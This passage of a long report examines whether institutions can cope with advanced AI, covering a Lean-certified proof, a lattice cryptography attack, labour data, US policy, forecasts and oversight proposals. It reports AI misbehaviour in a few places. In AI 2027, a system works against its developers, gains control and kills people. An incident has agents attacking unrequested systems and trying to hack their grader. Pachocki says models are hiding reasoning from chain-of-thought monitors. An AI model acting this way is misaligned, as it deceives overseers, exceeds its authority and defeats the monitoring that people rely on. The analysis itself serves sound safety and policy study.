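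虎嗅网 reports that Claude wrote the faster of those two checkers. The AI that helped produce the proof therefore also wrote a program that approved it, which would be worrying on its own. But that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics, and outsiders wrote several of the others in different programming languages.

This is the best evidence from 2026 against the claim that institutions cannot judge work they cannot follow. It took years of preparation. Developers introduced Lean in 2013, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts, and volunteers have been building Mathlib since 2017. Mathematics is also unusual because people had agreed for over a century on exactly what they wanted proved, whereas there is no comparable agreement on what a good tax reform would achieve.

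Certification showed that the proof is correct, but Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody has yet fully explained it for human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, will pay only after formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance. Its rules were written for human proofs, but in this case they may serve a different purpose by giving people time to understand a result they already know to be true.

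### A possible threat to encryption

Ten days after the proof, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems underlying lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based several encryption standards on lattice cryptography. If the attack had worked against these standards, organisations that had just begun adopting them would have had to start again.

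Anthropic had shown the results privately on 16 November to several cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that published its assessment on 30 November, the day the papers came out. The security firm Trail of Bits posted a guide for engineers a day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

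CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters mainly in theory. If designers enlarged each component of the system, the number of operations the attack needs would grow much more slowly than for earlier attacks. But the NIST standards keep the component size fixed and add more components instead. At the sizes in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The panel used AI models to help estimate this, so AI sped up the checking as well as the discovery.

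It predicts near-term improvements to the attack but leaves open whether they will make it practical. It therefore recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one encryption method with another. It also advises against postponing the switch to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems.

The response was fast partly because the experts had two weeks' notice, which Anthropic could have withheld. The answer was also easy to act on. NIST could reassure people with a short statement, but if the attack had been practical, NIST would have needed a replacement. It opened its competition for quantum-resistant standards in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024.

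Adoption takes longer still. The cryptographers judged the new attack within weeks, but banks, hospitals and phone makers will need years to replace the old systems, and they cannot all do it at once. NIST urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to the new standards, and Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in calling for a fast transition. The NSA also had a separate reason for urgency. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch that week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

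### Reviewing code

Software companies faced the same contrast between producing work and checking it. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company's AI reviewers would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Anthropic's AI reviewers may not catch enough bugs to keep up with the growth in code. Suppose each line is as likely as before to contain a bug, and the human reviewers are as good as before. With eight times as much code, an extra check that stops a third of the remaining bugs still lets through more than five times as many as before. It would have to stop seven out of eight to keep the number level. The real gap is probably smaller, because counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The AI reviewers may also improve as quickly as the AI that writes the code.

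GitHub can buy more computers to store its fourteenfold load, but the people who run each project still have to judge whether the extra changes are good. They are often the same open-source maintainers who could not keep up with reports of flaws.

### Jobs that never appeared

AI's effects on the labour market can be hard to notice. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

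The size of the gap depends on how fast white-collar jobs would have grown without the pandemic, and a small mistake about that could create the gap or remove it. Suppose there had been 50 million such jobs at the start, an invented round number. Growth of 1% a year instead of 1.5% would mean 1.6 million fewer jobs after six years, which is more than the whole estimated shortfall.

The timing also makes AI's role uncertain. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and AI could not yet work by itself for long. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology firms were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. AI could still explain much of the later decline, or employers might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times to see whether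 hiring slowed afterward.

Whatever the cause, existing institutions are poorly equipped to respond to this kind of job loss. American law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job. Neither helps a graduate who cannot find a first job, and nobody files a report when a company decides not to advertise a post. Japan's breaches reached a regulator within days, but the missing jobs came to light only after more than three years, as a statistical estimate.

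### Governments under pressure

The American government showed that it could act quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on the market on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both cases.

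Although the controls were an existing power, and using them looks like ordinary institutional adaptation, Congress wrote export law mainly to keep goods and technical knowledge from foreign rivals, not to decide which products a company may offer. An executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that a licensing system has developed in practice.

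The speed of the response does not show whether it was a good one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still keeping the framework's details secret in early November. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether the two models were dangerous, whether 19 days was long enough to make them safe, or whether the government made a mistake that a court should correct. The Lean community, by contrast, had published its tests before it had anything to apply them to.

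The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, took a different approach, relying on voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). That is about three months after the signing, much faster than most regulation, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

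Congress was slower, and by 4 December it had enacted none of its members' three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the proposals, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

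Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Evaluators would then be inspecting systems very different from those legislators had in mind, and would need the power to update their tests without returning to Congress.

A legislature can have plenty of time to consider a bill and still not pass it, because members disagree or companies lobby against it. A delay in Congress is therefore not necessarily a sign of overload. More staff would not settle a disagreement about whether AI needs a licence. Showing overload would require evidence that Congress wanted to act on AI but lacked the time or staff to do so.

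### Why some responses were faster

The cases differ in how people checked the work and in how many of them had to act.

| Case | How people checked | Who had to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Programs, in minutes | A few dozen volunteers | Certified in a day |
| Lattice attack | Experts with help from AI | One panel and one agency | Assessed in 14 to 17 days |
| Open-source flaws | Experts, flaw by flaw | Maintainers of many separate projects | 14% of reported serious flaws patched by 22 May |
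| Japanese breaches | Each company, after the attack | Every company that holds personal data | Emergency package three weeks after the October count |
| Anthropic's models | Officials, by unpublished criteria | One department | Withdrawn, then back after 19 days |

Being able to check work easily seems to have helped institutions most. A program can check a proof line by line against the same few rules whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the method should keep working as AI becomes more capable, even for a superintelligence's proofs. Engineers can use similar methods to prove that a program meets its specification, and wider use of them would ease the burden on code reviewers. But the specification could still be wrong, and nobody can write one for most of what courts and regulators decide.

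Preparation also mattered, but it depends on foresight. Buzzard saw that AI would soon produce proofs too long to read, and NIST began replacing vulnerable encryption years before anyone had a quantum computer able to break it. Japan's reporting rule did not stop the breaches, but because of it the government learned of the surge within weeks. A superintelligence could cause new kinds of problems that nobody had prepared for.

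Clear authority worked when a single body could carry out the decision. The Commerce Department had to deal with only one company, and Mozilla needed only its own engineers. The NCSC knew how to prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, but it had to persuade everyone else to take the necessary steps. Japan also relied on its companies to carry out decisions, so faster decisions inside them would have helped more than faster decisions at the top.

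These few cases include only problems that somebody noticed, and the successes had other advantages. Nobody was trying to deceive the people who checked the proof, and the lattice attack turned out to be harmless in practice. The proof is the more reliable precedent because the checkers would have rejected a false proof just as quickly, whereas NIST would have had far more to do if the attack had worked.

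The failures do not yet show a difference in kind. Maintainers needed more people and better tools, and in May they had only had weeks to get them. The view that AI overloads institutions would gain much more support if maintainers were still falling behind after several years of extra money and AI help. The share of serious flaws that they patch within the customary 90 days would be a good measure, because Anthropic already tracks reports and repairs and the number of flaws that AI finds is likely to keep rising.

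## Surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

Nobody can count problems that a superintelligence has yet to cause, so people rely on surveys, forecasts and invented scenarios. Most forecasters predict what AI will be able to do and when, which is of limited use for judging whether institutions could cope. Some have also tried to predict how society would change.

### When experts expect AI to outperform professionals

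The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median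 date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The typical expert gives this AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. That makes its arrival by 2050 less likely than not, at about 40%. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

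The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. The institute also asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Williams cites an earlier example from a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. But AI has improved fastest in software and mathematics, and the institute's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so its timing depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly.

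### How much they expect society to change

The panel also predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

Experts saw a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, but about a 20% chance that it would outperform professionals in every non-physical job by 2039. The gap may come partly from comparing averages with medians. If that doesn't explain all of it, some experts must think that AI could transform society while still doing worse than people at some non-physical jobs. In that case, AI's largest consequences could come before superintelligence.

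A technology's importance is a poor guide to whether institutions can cope with it. Insurers and state commissions more or less kept up with electricity, but they had about forty years to adapt. Surveys could more usefully ask whether courts will take twice as long to decide a case by 2035, or what would happen to courts if AI research became ten times faster. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked about social effects in hypothetical cases like the second, but it had only 18 participants.

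The institute's question closest to institutional capacity was whether AI would make people better or worse at difficult decisions. About 58% of experts expected people to get better, while the public was split between 37% who expected improvement and 39% who expected decline. Better decisions by individual judges would not necessarily shorten the wait for a hearing, though. Experts were also more likely to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (57.5%, compared with 42% of the public). Someone could, without contradiction, expect a positive overall effect and still expect institutions to fail, if they thought the benefits of cheaper medicine would outweigh the harm from overloaded courts.

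Surveys are better evidence about whether the public would support a response. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Over 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans. A lack of public support is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, although people who want regulation may disagree about what it should do.

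### Expectations inside and outside an AI company

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected the same for their own jobs.

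Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, but many stand to gain if investors expect rapid progress, and people who already expected it were more likely to join the company. Many of the staff write software, so their predictions about their own jobs could be right without applying to most other jobs.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about what those abilities would lead to.

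Experts showed the opposite pattern in the study by Karger and colleagues, for which the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed groups including 69 leading economists and 52 AI specialists. The difference may arise because most people share a simple idea of automation, that a machine does the work and the worker loses the job, whereas economists have several competing models. If so, better measurements of AI might bring the views of the public and Anthropic's staff closer together, but they would not settle the argument among economists.

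### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Anthropic has also modelled what would happen to the American economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
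| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios have no probabilities attached. The typical American's answers to the August survey imply an outcome close to the "substantial" scenario, though only 3,259 of the 10,980 respondents answered every question the model needs. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the growth implied by the median answers at 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff.

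In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than without AI, but workers' total income is almost the same, so owners of capital receive nearly all the gain. Knowledge workers as a group earn 31% less than without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could make up their loss by transferring about 9% of GDP to them each year, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off.

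Governments routinely use taxes and benefits, but none has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. Congress created Social Security in 1935 and Medicare 30 years later. In the model, the scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so Congress would have only about two years to act between the first clear evidence and 2030. Amodei acknowledges that AI may develop so fast that some of Anthropic's economic proposals become inadequate before anyone can carry them out.

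Current data do not show which path the economy is on. In July Peter McCrory, one of the model's creators, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Korinek and colleagues point out that this would be true both in a modest scenario and at the start of an extreme one.

Even some economists who expect AI to have little economic effect see sense in preparing for both outcomes. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter in July urging governments to study AI's economic effects and build guardrails. One of them was Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest.

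The model leaves out politics and policy responses, so it cannot predict whether Congress would make the transfer. Korinek and colleagues write that the question of which institutions could spread the gains is "beyond our framework". They also leave out catastrophes and advanced robots, and give AI only a small effect on the pace of discovery, so even their extreme scenario is not about superintelligence. In that scenario, AI affects only about half of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025, yet unemployment still rises above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed an early draft thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others objected that the modest scenario understates effects already visible.

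### Clark's forecast of automated AI research

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gives a 30% chance that this will happen by the end of 2027.

Clark thinks most AI research is routine engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI has become very good at several parts of this work. On a test of reproducing published research, for example, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But when asked to fine-tune small models, AI improved them only about half as much as human researchers did. Clark does not expect full automation of AI research sooner because AI has shown few signs of the creativity that occasionally changes the field. If AI research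 is not fully automated by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw.

This forecast is compatible with the institute's much later dates, because a system could automate AI research without being able to replace a good lawyer or school administrator. It concerns events inside a laboratory. Clark says he is not sure society is ready for the consequences, but he gives no probability that institutions would fail.

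He gives a numerical reason to worry about correction. Suppose that a method for giving AI the right values is 99.9% accurate, and that each generation of AI trains the next. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. But this assumes that nobody fixes the errors along the way. If inspectors fixed nine out of ten errors in each generation, accuracy would still be about 95% after 500 generations. The result depends on whether people can inspect each generation before it trains the next, and a company racing its rivals might not wait for them.

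### How the government loses control in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), begins with this kind of automation. AI systems at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, take over its research during 2027. The government helps protect the company from Chinese spies but leaves its managers in charge. By the summer, most human researchers there can no longer contribute much, and people outside the company know little about its newest system.

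In October a leaked memo reveals that this system may be working against its developers. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee the project. The committee could stop using the system, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The story has two endings, depending on what the committee decides.

In one ending, it carries on after some quick fixes. The system designs a successor that shares its goals, and the successor advises the people who are supposed to oversee it. Its advice is good, so they give it more and more responsibility, including in the armed forces. According to an interview on a Lawfare podcast, people discover that it has its own goals only after they have put it in charge of everything, and it then kills them.

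In the other ending, the committee slows down, and researchers learn how to give AI the goals they want. Humanity survives, but solving this technical problem does not save the existing system of government. The committee now controls a superintelligence. Its members include company executives and the president, and neither Congress nor the courts have much power over them.

In both endings, the government learns of the fault while it can still act. In the ending where the committee carries on, it fails because it cannot tell whether the fixes worked and fears losing a race. A reliable test of the system's goals, or an agreement with China that both sides could verify, might have changed its decision. The scenario is useful for finding weak points like these, whether or not events happen in this order.

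A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly as written. If it has seven steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 21% chance. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks specific hypotheses are worth exploring even if they are unlikely. The low probability of one scenario is not very reassuring, because a government could lose control in many other ways. Estimating the total risk would require a probability for each way, and no one has a complete list.

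Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on tabletop exercises, in which people play roles such as a president, a company director or a foreign government and decide what to do as events unfold. If real officials take part, an exercise can reveal practical problems, such as nobody knowing who has the authority to shut down a data centre. But the organisers have to decide in the rules whether a superintelligence would allow the shutdown, so the exercise can't test that.

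### Revisions and common ground

According to a note to *AI 2027*, the story roughly follows the timing its creators thought most likely, but their median dates for human-level AI were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still have a later median if most of the probability falls after 2027.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that several members of the team moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the team moved its dates slightly earlier still and said it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved. A few extra years would help the committee in the story only if someone used them to develop better tests or negotiate with China.

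The team published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that the government follows the team's advice, so it is not evidence that a real government would.

In November 2025, the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Both sides accept that AI may still fail at routine tasks through 2029, and that its economic effects will be at least comparable to the internet's. They also agree that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI the right values, so training alone cannot make it safe. They therefore oppose letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself unmonitored, and they support independent audits, transparency from developers and governments that can track what AI companies are doing.

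The two teams agree to a surprising extent, given how different their forecasts are. Their agreement suggests that a government could justify audits and monitoring without first deciding when superintelligence will arrive. They still disagree about whether those measures would be enough. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to produce AI so capable that predictions about its limits would no longer apply.

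### Disagreements about direction, speed and scale

To sort out these disagreements, Williams separates two kinds of claim made by people who expect superintelligence soon. Some claims are about direction, such as that AI will automate more AI research and transform the economy, and others are about how quickly this will happen and how far it will go. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments count only against the claims about speed and scale. He also thinks none of these arguments is conclusive, so governments should take seriously the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

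Each reading of the claim about institutions depends on a different part of the forecast. The overload reading depends mainly on speed, and the ability reading on scale. The correction reading might depend only on direction, since people could gradually hand over their jobs and decisions to AI. A government that expects AI to spread slowly therefore has a reason to worry less about overload, but not less about dependence on AI.

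People still disagree about the direction of some effects, especially on jobs. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts those who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade with those who expect it to create more opportunities than it destroys. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 American adults, respondents expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

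Forecasters also have a better record on the technology than on its social effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 whose technical predictions were remarkably accurate. But he has conceded that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They add that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened by September 2025. Kokotajlo's record therefore gives good reason to take the account of AI research in *AI 2027* seriously, but much less reason to trust its account of how the oversight committee would behave.

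## Whether capacity can be raised or AI slowed

In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee must quickly decide whether to trust an AI system, without a reliable test of the system's goals. Real governments could develop such tests before they need them, or slow AI down until the tests are ready. Better tests would let institutions decide faster, and a slowdown would give them more time, so either could relieve an overload. Both would help much less if the tests never worked on a superintelligence, or if nobody could act on the results.

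### Using AI to oversee AI

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. He thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems.

A trial at Anthropic in April 2026 tested whether a weak supervisor can reliably train a stronger system, a problem that any overseer of a superintelligence would face. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Anthropic's AI agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models, and people had chosen the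 problem and written the scoring rules.

AI could also take over routine work that keeps officials from harder cases. In the same month, Anthropic's AI made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Government departments also have neglected repairs to make, but their staff may not be able to use such tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest changing the rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies and training staff early.

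All of that is ordinary administration, and it would help with overload. It might do less to improve decisions because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also note, officials often choose advisers for loyalty or familiarity.

### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public role, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Rost argues that even if the system tried to do the job properly, it would fail four of six conditions people usually expect such institutions to meet.

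Much of the difficulty is in overseeing a superintelligence. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. These checks work separately, so one can catch what another misses. With a superintelligence, overseers might be unable to follow its reasoning, judge its answers or be sure that a penalty would work. Suppose that three checks each miss 20% of serious mistakes. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of those mistakes get past all three, but as many as 20% could if all three checks depend on the same committee and it doesn't understand the system.

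Rost thinks better design could limit the system's remit and stop its failures from spreading. But he thinks design alone could not give citizens reasons they understand, or real power to contest the decisions of a system that would always be far more capable than they are. If that is right, some failures would remain however much governments spent on oversight, which supports both the ability reading and the correction reading.

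However, Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently, so part of the conclusion follows from the definition. Experiments such as Anthropic's are better evidence of whether a real superintelligence would leave overseers unable to do so. Rost also assumes a single system and acknowledges that several systems with different aims might check one another. That would restore some independent evaluation, unless similar training had given them all the same blind spots.

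### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for harm than restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend building technical expertise in government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. They would also protect a free press and other foundations of democracy that AI might weaken. Governments could do this without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, and most of it would be useful even if it never did. For example, a hospital that practises working from paper records can keep treating patients whether a criminal, a faulty patch or a flood has shut down its computers.

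They warn that restrictions could make society more fragile. If only a few companies could build powerful models, much of the economy would rely on the same ones, and a flaw in any of them could cause widespread damage. If a powerful model leaked anyway, people who had relied on the restrictions might have no other defence.

Resilience is a good answer to overload. It also helps with one part of the correction reading, because an agency that can still work without AI can switch off a faulty system. But restrictions may be justified, despite the fragility they create, for dangers such as an engineered pandemic, which could kill the people needed for recovery.

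### OpenAI's New Deal

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI warns that, on the way to superintelligence, "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Its 13 pages of ideas, published in April 2026, range from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive compared the ideas to the New Deal.

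The comparison with the New Deal fits a difference of degree better than a difference in kind. The New Deal changed American life enormously, but Congress created it with statutes, taxes and new agencies. Congress also acted late, passing the first New Deal laws in 1933, more than three years after the stock market crash, when about a quarter of American workers had no job.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that such large changes would require a hard political fight, and that the AI industry should put its lobbying money and skills into one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the suggestions on audits and incident reports, but pointed out that OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a political group opposing the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.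 Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard much the same ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, and thought they lacked a plan for carrying them out.

Tech Policy Press objects that the paper would have governments do safety research that OpenAI once promised to do itself. It reports that OpenAI promised one safety team 20% of its computing power but gave the team only 1–2% before dissolving it. Even so, governments may need to do some of this research, because a regulator that relies on a company's tests may not notice when the tests are bad.

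### What cannot wait for better AI

One argument for leaving most of these problems to AI is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one with the right goals can solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For example, there is little point in spending more on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster.

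But some problems will arrive too early for this. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not undo this if the same group controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI could take power more easily with help from people who already had some.

In other cases the problem comes late but can only be prevented early. Superintelligence might not speed up treaty negotiations much, and agreeing to share power becomes harder once people know who will have it. The United States and China could each promise now that if they build superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. After the race, the winner would have no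 reason to make that promise and might be strong enough to break an earlier one, so the agreement would need some way to bind the winner.

AI researchers could also refuse to work for companies that cross agreed limits, but this would put pressure on the companies only while they still need researchers. These are all reasons to limit power before anyone has too much of it, so they apply mainly to the correction reading.

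MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest reducing overload by agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Officials would then not have to spend the first months arguing about whether it had begun.

### From aircraft to nuclear material

Governments could also tighten the rules in stages as AI becomes more dangerous. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating the most advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Either a government agency or approved private organisations would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or withdraw a model only if it posed an unacceptable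 risk, a restriction meant to limit political favouritism.

Aviation shows the value of such a power and one way it can fail. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. But the two crashes had killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much of the safety approval to Boeing. Private testers of AI would need enough independence to fail a model even when its maker wanted to sell it.

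Grounding works for airliners because they can't be copied quickly. But if someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), no regulator can recall every copy. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aircraft. He leaves the stricter rules for later, but they would probably have to cover who may build or keep such a system, as well as who may sell it.

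AI can also do damage before anyone sells it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in November Amodei called for risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

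Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that safety rules can raise costs for smaller competitors and so protect the largest firms. OpenAI responds in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by proposing that the strictest rules apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. That would exempt most start-ups, but one close to catching up with those laboratories would still face the strictest rules.

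Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they have followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

### Why AI companies asked for a slowdown

Pachocki's main reason for caution is that OpenAI is getting worse at monitoring its own models. It relies heavily on reading their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI tries not to train this text directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. The models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

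This is some of the most direct evidence for the correction reading, because overseers are losing a way to notice faults as systems become more capable. Pachocki hopes researchers can repair the method or combine it with tools that look inside the network. He believes no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Yet OpenAI is still working towards automated AI research, because he thinks that is the only way to stay at the frontier.

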